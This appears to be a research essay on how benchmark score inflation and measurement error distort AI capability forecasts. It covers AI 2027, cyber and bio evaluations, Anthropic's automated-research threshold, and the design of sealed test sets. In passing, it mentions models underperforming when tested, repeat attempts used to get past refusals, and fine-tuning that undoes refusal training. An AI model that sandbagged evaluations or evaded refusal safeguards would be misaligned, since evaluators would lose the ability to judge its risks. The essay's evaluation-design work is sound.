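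The clearest examples of forecasts that were too early come from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In early 2026, the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that the scenario's measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted.

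The group had also overestimated how much AI was speeding up software research, mainly because its estimate for the start of 2025 was too high. In a randomised trial by METR, open-source developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025. Inflated benchmark scores could cause this kind of mistake by making a model look more useful than it is, but so could the difference between tidy test problems and ordinary work.

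Naam makes a similar comparison for 2026. At 80% success, the original *AI 2027* scenario implied time horizons 111 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its internal research tasks, and 114 times as long as those Google measured. A factor of 111 is 6.8 doublings, or about two years of progress at the current pace. However, the scenario's horizons were for coding tasks like METR's, not messy research work. Naam also lists the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, which would make the internal horizons too short.

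### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the project's authors had pushed their forecast for fully automated coding from 2027 to the early 2030s because progress seemed slower than they had expected. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the authors, moved his personal median forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

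The largest change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who previously expected the fastest progress, had given even odds of reaching that point before 2029.

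Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, together with METR's guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. They infer that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied under a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

That looks like a serious error on the late side, but the outcome is itself measured partly by test scores. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR's estimate uses an Anthropic index that combines many tests, most with clear goals and checkable answers. The index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards, a speed-up of 1.9 times with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, METR's estimates ranged from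 1.1 to 2.9. If score inflation accounted for 5 of the 29 points and none of the earlier 15, the true speed-up would be 1.6.

The group has tried to rely less on benchmarks. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew what time horizon would correspond to automated coding, or whether any finite one would. They added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up software engineers.

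In November, Lifland and colleagues made a simple extrapolation of recent AI progress on tests, which put the superhuman researcher in July or September 2027. Extending the trend in Anthropic's automation of its own research tasks gave late 2027, and extending the productivity gains that staff reported gave mid-2028. Inflated test scores would make the test-based date the earliest, as it is here. But they say the productivity method could be wrong in either direction. Staff may exaggerate their gains, which would make the date too early, and progress may be faster than the exponential curve assumes, which would make it too late.

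### How late errors can hide inflation

Recent forecasts have often predicted progress later than it happened, including those for Cybench, RE-Bench, revenue, weapons risk and time horizons. *AI 2027* and the forecasts for SWE-bench Verified are the main exceptions. Benchmark score inflation has therefore not been large enough to make forecasts consistently too early. The most likely reason forecasts were late is that progress sped up after reasoning models arrived, which few trend lines fitted to earlier data could have predicted.

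This doesn't rule out inflation. Suppose a forecaster expected time horizons to keep doubling every 207 days, but true horizons doubled every 3.6 months. After a year, the forecaster would have expected 1.8 doublings when 3.3 had happened, so the forecast would be too low by a factor of three. If inflation had made the starting horizon three times too long, the two errors would cancel and the forecast would look perfect. In a year when progress didn't speed up, the same inflation would make the forecast predict capabilities too early.

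Past forecasts that were too late also don't justify shifting every new forecast earlier. A forecaster who already uses the faster trend has corrected for the acceleration, but not for any inflation in recent scores.

### Widening the interval

Forecasters can also mislead themselves by reusing data. They choose a starting date, a curve and a set of tasks, often after seeing the results of the alternatives, then publish an interval as if they had tried only one version. *The Validation Crisis* (Saks, 2026) compares this to a trader who tests two hundred strategies on past prices and reports the best.

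Saks's "Deflated Capability Forecast" adapts a correction developed by finance researchers that estimates how well the best of N versions would look by luck alone, then widens the forecast's interval accordingly. In an invented example, a forecast has a central date of 2031 and an interval of 2028 to 2034. The forecaster disclosed 8 versions, but indirect evidence suggests up to 200, so Saks uses the geometric mean, 40. The corrected interval runs from 2028 to late 2035. A further adjustment for regulation applies only to forecasts of when businesses will deploy the technology.

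Before doing the calculation, Saks registered a prediction that the method would widen the interval of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast by a factor of at least 2.3. Aschenbrenner had projected AI at the level of an AI researcher by 2027. The calculation gave a factor of 1.285, which would widen a ten-year interval to about 13 years, rather than the predicted 23 or more. Saks reports the failure and attributes it to the prediction rather than the method. The result doesn't show that 1.285 is the right factor, because the method depends on N, a value that forecasters rarely disclose and Saks calls speculative.

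Widening intervals for untested choices is still sensible. In the 2025 survey, respondents' 80% intervals contained the outcome about 81% of the time on the five benchmarks, but only 58% of the time for revenue, where they had less data to extrapolate. But Saks's correction widens intervals only on the late side. This would have made *AI 2027* more accurate, but it would have moved the RE-Bench forecast of Pimpale and colleagues further from the truth, since a model matched the experts about a year before the forecast's central date.

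## Whether tests for dangerous capabilities are affected

A company can't tell from coding benchmarks alone whether a model has reached a capability threshold, so it also runs tests for specific dangers. The main dangers that AI companies track are cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI that automates AI research. Developers usually see fewer of the questions in these tests, and a high score can bring burdensome obligations as well as customers. Adaptive reuse should therefore inflate these scores less than scores on public benchmarks, but underestimating a model's capabilities becomes a greater concern.

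### Cyberattacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking ability of leading models since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. One is a suite of 96 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, at four levels from technical novice to expert. The other uses cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must break into step by step. AISI runs the models itself, so developers don't need to see the tasks. But it publishes some of the results, which developers can use to choose later models.

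Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on expert-level tasks, compared with 52.4% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 also became the second model, after Claude Mythos Preview, to complete an AISI cyber range called The Last Ones. Adaptive overfitting should build up gradually, so it is unlikely to explain such a large jump on two different kinds of test. The ranges are easier than real targets in some ways, because they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

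Companies also run their own cyber tests. Anterola and colleagues point out that outsiders often can't check whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the companies keep these tests private. A company has reason to want a high score, since security teams will pay for a model that finds flaws, but also a low one, since crossing the threshold commits it to stronger safeguards. Even a company that ignores cyber scores will tend to raise them by making its models better at programming.

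Anthropic dropped the cyber category from its policy in February 2026, though it continued to test for it, so it has no cyber threshold to forecast. The thresholds that other companies do have are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they chose their attack volumes and success rates as illustrations. Removing a few points of inflation from a test score would reduce that uncertainty only slightly.

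### Kimi K3's uneven scores

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and was soon to let anyone download its parameters. The company's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* reported that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but consistently beat the other models the company tested. Public votes were even more favourable. K3 tied GPT-5.6 Sol and beat the standard version of Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's general text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* adds that K3 led Fable 5 by 44 points in WebDev Arena, where people compare web pages built by two models. With that lead, people should prefer K3's page about 56% of the time.

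A week after the release, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published much weaker results from two tests in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The model earns credit for each stage of an attack, up to full control of the target. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a simulated network of about 20 machines. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

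The table compares K3 with the leading US models and with GLM-5.2, previously the strongest downloadable model at hacking. The exact ExploitBench percentages come from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading US models | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebDev Arena rating | 1,678 | 1,634 (Fable 5) | – |
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% | 24.4% |
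| ExploitBench, full control | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| The Last Ones, average steps | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 | 11 of 32 |
| The Last Ones, complete attacks | 1 of 10 | up to 7 of 10 | – |

The 44-point gap on ExploitBench is too large to be chance. With 41 tasks, each score has a standard error of at most about 7 points, so the gap is more than four times the standard error of the difference.

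K3 trailed the US models and beat GLM-5.2 on both ExploitBench, a public benchmark, and AISI's own range. If K3's strength came mainly from exposure to public tests, it should have done relatively well on ExploitBench. Its results differ by subject rather than by whether the test was public, so comparing them can't measure how much exposure inflates scores.

Several other explanations fit the results. Moonshot presented K3 as a model for long programming projects, knowledge work and reasoning, so it may have put less effort into hacking. The choice of comparison models also matters. The institutes compared K3 with the US models that were best at hacking, with those models' safeguards switched off. On public leaderboards, K3 was compared with models that had their safeguards on and that people had ranked for other skills.

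The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a training set built from its models' answers would contain few answers to such requests. K3 could then have learned programming from Claude without learning to build exploits. The accusation remains unproven. Distillation would not by itself mean K3's public scores were inflated, since a model can gain real skills from another model's answers.

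K3 may also have the necessary knowledge but fail to use it reliably over long tasks. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports that K3 did well on short, well-defined tasks. It was the first downloadable model Irregular had seen solve any of the multi-stage attacks in a suite called CyScenarioBench, but it solved nothing in open-ended research into flaws in real software. If the 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and independent, a model would need about a 93% chance of success at each step to finish one attack in ten, and nearly 99% to finish seven in ten. A small difference in reliability that would hardly show on short public tests can therefore make a large difference to how often a model completes an attack on a range.

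The evidence that K3 had adapted to its public benchmarks is weak. K3 seldom reproduced hidden test rules, though its successor, K3.1 Pro, often did. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, the institutes ran only a few cyber tests, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone.

Even without inflation, K3's leaderboard rank would mislead a forecaster. A forecaster might predict when downloadable models will reach a dangerous level of hacking ability by adding the usual delay to the date for closed models. K3's rank suggests almost no delay, but AISI found in earlier tests that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four to seven months before it. Using the leaderboard instead of AISI's delay would make the predicted date four to seven months earlier. AISI's figure may not hold either, because it predates any attempt by developers of downloadable models to match the large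 jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

### Biological weapons

Developers test for biological risk with written questions about laboratory work, experts' judgements of a model's advice, and uplift trials. In an uplift trial, some people attempt a task with a model's help and others without it, and the uplift is the difference between the two groups' results. Developers and their contractors keep many of the questions and tasks private, partly because publishing them could help an attacker. The developer sees the results and usually publishes a summary.

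Adaptive reuse is probably less of a problem for tests of dangerous capabilities than for programming benchmarks. Few customers choose a model for its knowledge of dangerous viruses, so companies have little commercial reason to raise that score, although training for ordinary biology research may raise it. Uplift trials are also too slow and expensive to repeat for every version of a model, because each one needs new participants. Written questions are much easier to reuse, and even private ones can influence a developer's choices if the same staff see the scores repeatedly.

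The larger difficulty is deciding how a score relates to the threshold for a dangerous capability. Anterola and colleagues use a method that multiplies the number of attempted attacks by the chance of success and the harm from each success. For cyberattacks, they could draw on records of past incidents and results from cyber ranges. Biological attacks have left far less evidence, which Anterola and colleagues found too thin to support any numerical limit. Without a threshold on the same scale as the scores, we can't convert an inflated score into a forecast error in months. When a company announces that a model has crossed a threshold, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it moved from "Medium" to "High", it relies on expert judgement as well as test results.

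### Why dangerous-capability scores can be too low

A score that understates a model's ability makes the predicted date of crossing a capability threshold too late. Refusals are the simplest cause. If a model can solve 80% of a set of hacking tasks but refuses a tenth of them at random, it scores 72%. That difference is 0.44 in log-odds, or nearly three months of progress at the recent pace on METR's tasks. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks, mainly those that involved working out what a program does from its compiled form, but a few repeat attempts were enough to get past the refusals.

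Developers may also remove dangerous material from the training data, especially in biology. The released model is then less capable in that area, so its low score is accurate. But the score may understate what an attacker could do with a downloadable model, because the attacker can train it further on the missing material. Attackers can often use further training to undo refusal training too. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether the threshold applies to the released model or to modified versions that others could make.

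Weak prompting and tools can cause larger errors. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.2 log-odds higher with the best public agent than with Pimpale and colleagues' simple agent. That equals about 14 months of progress at the 207-day doubling time, and is more than any inflation researchers have measured in recent leading models. AISI says its setup probably underestimates the capabilities of downloadable models slightly, because it did not try to maximize their performance.

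Weak tools that limit every model equally don't distort comparisons between models, but they still make the predicted date for reaching a fixed threshold too late. AISI's comparisons still held when it raised the token limit on each task from 2.5 million to 50 million and used the full suite.

A model may also underperform when it is tested, which would make its score too low.

Very hard tests can hide progress altogether. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, and a few months later the leading models began to solve it. The test would have given forecasters no warning. They can't extend a trend from scores of zero, because the log-odds of zero are infinitely negative. Partial credit, such as counting completed steps on a cyber range, avoids this problem.

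Some of these errors also change the slope of a trend. If companies train each new model to refuse more hacking requests, and testers don't remove the refusals, measured progress will be slower than real progress. Better tools have the opposite effect when testers use them only with recent models, because part of the measured progress comes from the tools. Correcting for reuse but not for these errors can make a forecast worse.

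### Automated AI research

Anthropic's evidence for its AI-research threshold has come largely from inside the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal test suites, monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a survey of how staff use the models. Anthropic's researchers hold many of the questions and see the scores while they develop the next model, and adaptive reuse is most likely under these conditions.

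AI companies also have a strong reason to raise the scores, because a model that is good at AI research helps them build its successor. But crossing the threshold for dangerous capabilities commits a company to more security work and closer monitoring. These incentives don't simply cancel out, because the desire for better research models affects training, while the prospect of extra security and monitoring affects how the company interprets the results.

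Asking staff about their productivity avoids benchmarks but has other problems. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and coarse answer options, and METR's own earlier research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately.

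### Thresholds based on the rate of progress

Under the rate-based threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose for AI research, evaluators only check whether a new model breaks from the earlier trend, so they don't need to decide what a particular score means. The researchers argue that this procedure covers the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although their wording differs. Evaluators also don't need to estimate the harm from automated research, which could contribute to many different dangers.

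Bias in the slope of a benchmark trend directly affects any warning based on that trend. The warning can come too early or too late, depending on whether the score inflation is recent or long-standing.

The choice of baseline can matter even more. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its capability index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. An evaluator who used the years before 2024 as the baseline would have come close to declaring that the rate of progress had doubled before AI was contributing much to research. If the rate then doubled, the same evaluator would measure nearly four times the baseline rate.

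Anthropic's policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. As Zinner explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the rate has doubled when the company makes as much progress in one year as it would otherwise expect in two, which is different from doubling its researchers' productivity. A doubling meets the policy's threshold only if the trend also seems likely to bring further acceleration. A company can also reach the threshold without a measured doubling, by building a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

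Measuring a rate takes time, so an alarm based only on past progress will also tend to be late. Suppose the true rate suddenly doubled. Six months later, the average rate over the previous twelve months would be only 1.5 times the old rate, and it would take a year for that average to double. A shorter window would reveal the change sooner but give a noisier estimate, because it would include fewer models. Anthropic's policy allows for this delay by letting the company declare the threshold met when it expects a doubling, before it has observed one.

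### Anthropic's decision

In its public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but that Anthropic still considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded 2.

METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. At that level, a bias equal to 3% of the old rate of progress could change the conclusion about whether the threshold had been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed it, though it agrees that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR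 and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

The wider investigation lasted eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The main public measurement was Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index, which combines internal and external benchmarks, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains.

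The result depends considerably on which models are included. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up used Anthropic's models alone. Mowshowitz reports that an earlier estimate was about 1.7 and that adding recent internal models raised it. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

METR offers two possible reasons for the fall to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look too fast, or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more heavily than Anthropic does. If that tuning inflated measured progress in both periods, it would hide part of a real acceleration, and 1.4 would be too low. METR therefore sees a real possibility that tuning to benchmarks affects the measurement closest to this threshold, but does not establish by how much.

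Other evidence supports a large speed-up, though not very firmly. Cotra worked out how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work for overall progress to be twice as fast. Progress comes from computing power and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, better methods have to arrive about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, so Cotra assumes that the speed-up in their work is roughly the square of the speed-up in methods. Allowing for uncertainty in the size and cause of the acceleration, researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast, and perhaps 10 times once the easiest ideas have run out.

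Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. Under the same assumptions, with computing power and better methods contributing equally before the acceleration, an overall speed-up of 1.4 would require a factor of about 3. The staff's reports therefore fit a doubling better than a speed-up of 1.4, but METR's objections to the earlier survey give reason to doubt such reports.

Anthropic's filings for its planned sale of shares show how quickly its position changed. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it acknowledged that this had happened before and said it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 9 November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The next day, it declared the threshold met,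 based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The last two statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's progress over time.

No benchmark score triggered the decision, so an inflated score could not have moved the date directly, as it moves an ordinary forecast. Inflation could still have influenced the outcome through the tests Anthropic uses to measure its overall rate of progress. The company did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

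Outsiders can't check the forecasts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Zinner notes that the redactions covered forecasts of how future models would perform. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Publishing the forecasts after the models are released would let others check whether the forecasts were too high, though the test scores used to judge them could also be inflated.

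## When to run fresh held-out tests

Fresh tests can show how much of a score is inflation, but each one loses its value once developers start responding to its results. Evaluators therefore need a supply of sealed sets, meaning tests that no model has taken, and a plan for when to test, how many questions to use, how to compare one set with the next, and what to tell developers afterwards.

### The longest safe interval

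Companies want a warning before a model reaches a capability threshold, so they can set an alert level below it. The distance between the two is the safety margin. In the worst case, a company's best model falls just short of the alert level in one test, and a new version passes it the next day. Nobody finds out until the next test. The evaluators then need time to run that test, and the company needs time to install safeguards. All of this has to happen before progress uses up the margin:

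interval ≤ (margin in doublings × doubling time) − testing time − preparation time

If the alert level is two doublings below the threshold, the margin lasts 7.2 months at the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported. If testing takes one month and the safeguards take three, the longest safe interval between tests is 3.2 months.

If the threshold is one month of work, this alert level would be a time horizon of about 42 hours. The best models can already finish tasks that take a person about a working week, so a company with this threshold and margin would need to start preparing now.

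The table keeps the four months of testing and preparation fixed and varies the speed of progress.

| Doubling time | Longest interval with a two-doubling margin | Margin needed to test every three months | Margin needed to test every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 9.6 months | 1.0 doublings | 1.5 doublings |
| 3.6 months | 3.2 months | 1.9 doublings | 2.8 doublings |
| 1.8 months | none | 3.9 doublings | 5.6 doublings |

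If the pace of progress doubled again, a two-doubling margin would give too little warning even with continuous testing. The company would have to set the alert level lower or prepare its safeguards in advance.

The margin must also allow for measurement error. On METR's January 2026 suite, the upper bound of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate, or 1.2 doublings above it. If a model's true horizon could be that much longer than measured, a two-doubling margin may be only 0.8 doublings, which lasts less than three months. To keep the 3.2-month interval, the evaluators would need a margin of 3.2 doublings.

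Progress can also jump from one model to the next. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon was about 2.5 times that of Opus 4.5, released only two and a half months earlier. A company that tested only on fixed dates could use such a model for weeks before learning that it had passed the alert level, so companies should also test each major new model before using it.

Regular fresh tests also limit the error in forecasts. In the earlier example, inflation made measured progress 25% faster than real progress. A forecaster who starts from a fresh result and then relies on exposed scores will overestimate current ability by a quarter of the time since the fresh test. After 3.2 months, the error is 0.8 months of real progress, and after a year it is three months. To correct the rate of progress as well as the starting point, the forecaster needs fresh results from at least two dates.

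### What should trigger a test

A fixed schedule is the easiest trigger for outsiders to check, but its interval becomes too long when progress speeds up. Six months covered 0.9 doublings when the doubling time was 207 days, and covers 1.7 at the current pace. If a company's progress doubled in speed, as METR estimated for Anthropic, a schedule based on the historical rate would let the company use up the margin twice as fast as planned.

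Another option is to test after a fixed amount of progress. Shah and colleagues note that companies can't run evaluations constantly, and describe safety buffers set either in months or in "effective compute", which is training computation adjusted for improvements in method. A company knows roughly how much computation it has used without running a test, so it can test more often when training speeds up. But this trigger doesn't account for gains from better tools and prompting after training.

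A company could also use public benchmark scores to trigger fresh held-out tests. If the scores are inflated, the company tests sooner than necessary, which costs money but doesn't harm safety. It tests too late if the model refuses many tasks or the benchmark is too easy to show further gains.

Counting the scores that evaluators have reported back serves a different purpose, protecting the questions. By the coin-toss formula, a developer who exploited every exact score as fully as possible could inflate its result on a 1,570-question test by five points after about 39 scores. Ordinary development would probably take far longer to cause that much inflation, but evaluators can't see how developers use the results. Under a cautious plan, evaluators would therefore run a test on a fixed date, after a fixed amount of progress or when a major new model arrives, whichever comes first, and would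 retire a set of questions after a fixed number of scores.

### What companies have promised

When Google DeepMind (2024) introduced its safety framework, it promised to run its tests "frequently enough that we have notice before that threshold is reached". This states the interval rule without the numbers outsiders would need to check it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria. Seven scored 10% or less on how often they test for dangerous capabilities because they had not committed to a regular schedule. Anthropic, the only company to specify both a time interval and an amount of computation, scored 100% but has since rewritten its policy. The table shows the most specific commitments, along with Google's.

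| Company | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | A risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable models |
| Google (April 2026) | An assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, and of later versions if they are materially more capable |
| Naver | Every three months, or when performance increases sixfold |
| Microsoft | At least every six months |
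| G42 | Internal reports of test results at least every six months |

At the current pace, a six-month interval requires a margin of 2.8 doublings, so the alert level would have to be about a seventh of the threshold. Naver's three-month limit requires a margin of 1.9 doublings. If Naver measured performance by time horizon, its sixfold trigger would rarely apply before the three-month limit, because a sixfold increase now takes about nine months.

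Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows the company to publish a risk report up to 30 days after the date it covers, about the month assumed above for testing. Between reports, the company promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Those 30 days start only once the company has made that determination, so it must already have tested the model or noticed its abilities in some other way.

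Stelling and colleagues criticise the same weakness in Google DeepMind's policy. The company said it might test more often if the rate of progress suggested that its "safety buffer" was no longer adequate, but it did not define the buffer. The reviewers argue that how often a company tests should not depend on noticing a jump in capability, since it would need regular tests to notice one. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the wording and still gives no length for the buffer. It does explain that the alert level is meant to flag when a model may reach the threshold before the next full assessment. If a model reaches the alert level but Google judges that it is still far from the threshold, the company may move the alert level.

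Neither Anthropic nor Google requires new questions in its timing rules. A company could meet these rules by running the same tests every quarter, which would give its staff more chances to adapt to them.

### How many questions a test needs

Luck with the questions affects both of the scores in a public-to-fresh gap, so each set needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

questions, where p₁ and p₂ are the model's true scores on the two kinds of question and δ is the smallest gap the evaluator wants to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no gap. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means that it detects a real gap of size δ four times out of five. For a gap of five points with scores near 50%, n is 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.0025, or about 1,570.

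| Questions in each set | Smallest gap reliably detected, near 50% | Equivalent progress at the current pace |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 points | 5 months |
| 400 | 10 points | 2.4 months |
| 1,570 | 5 points | 1.2 months |
| 9,800 | 2 points | 0.5 months |

The last column uses the earlier conversion from METR's curve. Bandi and colleagues could reliably detect only gaps of about 8.5 points or more between the halves of MCP-Atlas, and most of the gaps they found were smaller. Inflation is even harder to detect when scores are high. When a model scores about 90%, inflation equivalent to 1.2 months raises its score by less than two points, and detecting it takes about 4,400 questions in each set.

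Comparing two models takes far fewer questions if both answer the same ones, as with the MNIST digits. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) presents a formula for this case:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Here ω² measures how much the difference between the models varies from question to question, σ² measures the randomness in each model's answers, and K is the number of attempts at each question. In the paper's example, going from one attempt to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing the answers makes differences of about 8 points detectable between typical models. Averaging many attempts as well reduces this to 2 to 4 points.

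Pairing can't work in the same way for a public-to-fresh comparison, because the two sets contain different questions. Repeating each task helps only a little, because the attempts usually give the same result. GPT-5 had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks near its time horizon. If it solved those half the time, unlimited attempts per task would reduce the number of tasks needed only from 1,570 to about 1,050.

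All these numbers are minimums. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors reported in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If that applied here, detecting a five-point gap would take between 4,400 and 9,800 questions in each set. A common mistake is to count several versions of a question as separate questions, although a model that solves one version will probably solve the others.

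### Paying for long tasks

Sets of this size are realistic for short questions but not for the long tasks that matter most to forecasts. METR's collection has 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and comparing two sets of that size could reliably detect only gaps of about 36 points or more.

If the $150,000 or more that METR spent on timing people paid for all 2,529 hours of recorded work, each hour cost about $60. Timing one person's attempt at each of 1,570 week-long tasks would take 62,800 hours and cost $3.8 million, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. METR would need nearly 120 people working full-time to repeat this every 3.2 months. Timing the same number of month-long tasks would cost about $16 million each time.

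AI can't yet take over the design work, since METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. Evaluators can still reduce the cost in several ways:

- They can do without human times when they only want to measure a public-to-fresh gap. This requires two equally difficult sets, and they can use older models to check the difficulty.
- They can make the public set much larger than the fresh one. This cuts the fresh questions needed for a five-point gap to about 785.
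- They can combine results over time. Four quarterly sets of 400 give 1,600 fresh questions in a year, which is enough to detect an average gap of five points if the public set is equally large.

Warning that a model is near the alert level also takes fewer questions than measuring inflation. If a model has about an even chance of solving each of 100 independent tasks, its score has a standard error of five percentage points, which is equivalent to 0.2 in log-odds, a third of a doubling, or 1.2 months of progress. A company can therefore use a small sealed set to estimate roughly how close a model is to the alert level, even though the set is too small to detect most inflation. It could run one every quarter for warnings and combine a year's results to estimate how much its public scores are inflated.

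### Comparing one set with the next

Each new set will differ somewhat in difficulty from the last. Evaluators can correct for this by running older models on both sets. In log-odds, the correction is

corrected score = new model's score on the new set + (older model's score on the old set − its score on the new set)

Suppose an older model scores 50% on the old set and 40% on the new one. A new model that scores 60% on the new set would then have scored about 69% on the old one. Without this correction, the evaluators would underestimate its progress by 2.4 months.

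To keep past score inflation out of the correction, evaluators should base it on results from when each test set was still sealed, or on results from a model released before both sets.

The correction adds some noise. If the two models' results on each question were uncorrelated and both scored near 50%, detecting a five-point gap with the correction would take 3,140 questions in each set, rather than the 1,570 needed without it. If the correlation were 0.5, the correction would require no extra questions, because luck that affected both models would cancel out.

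Errors also build up if evaluators link each set only to the one before. With 400 questions in each set, linking two sets through one older model has a standard error of up to 0.14 in log-odds, or about 0.85 months of progress. After eight quarterly links, the standard error could reach 2.4 months. Evaluators can avoid this by running the same older model on every set, which links each one directly to the first. A downloadable model is best because no company can withdraw it and evaluators can run it on their own computers without showing anyone the questions.

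Older models can't be used to compare the difficulty of two task sets when they fail nearly every task in the new one. Evaluators can instead carry some sealed tasks over from the old set. If a new model solves 70% of the carried-over tasks and 60% of the new ones, and the carried-over tasks were of average difficulty in the old set, the new tasks are probably harder. But the carried-over tasks may also have leaked. An older model that still solves some of the tasks can help separate these explanations. If it shows the same difference, the new tasks are harder, but if only the newest models do better on the carried-over tasks, leakage is more likely.

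The tasks that METR kept in its January 2026 revision were not sealed in this sense, because METR had already published time horizons based on them.

Evaluators also need to grade every round the same way. In MCP-Atlas, three language models separately graded every answer, and a model's overall score differed by 2.1 to 4.6 points depending on the grader. Changing the grader between rounds could therefore create an apparent gap of nearly five points between public and fresh test scores. To avoid this, evaluators can save the older models' answers and regrade them with the new grader.

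Automatic question-writing makes the sets more consistent. Liang and colleagues generated their test 32 times from the same research papers, and one model's scores had a standard deviation of less than a point. Randomness in the generator therefore matters little, but next year's papers could still produce harder or easier questions.

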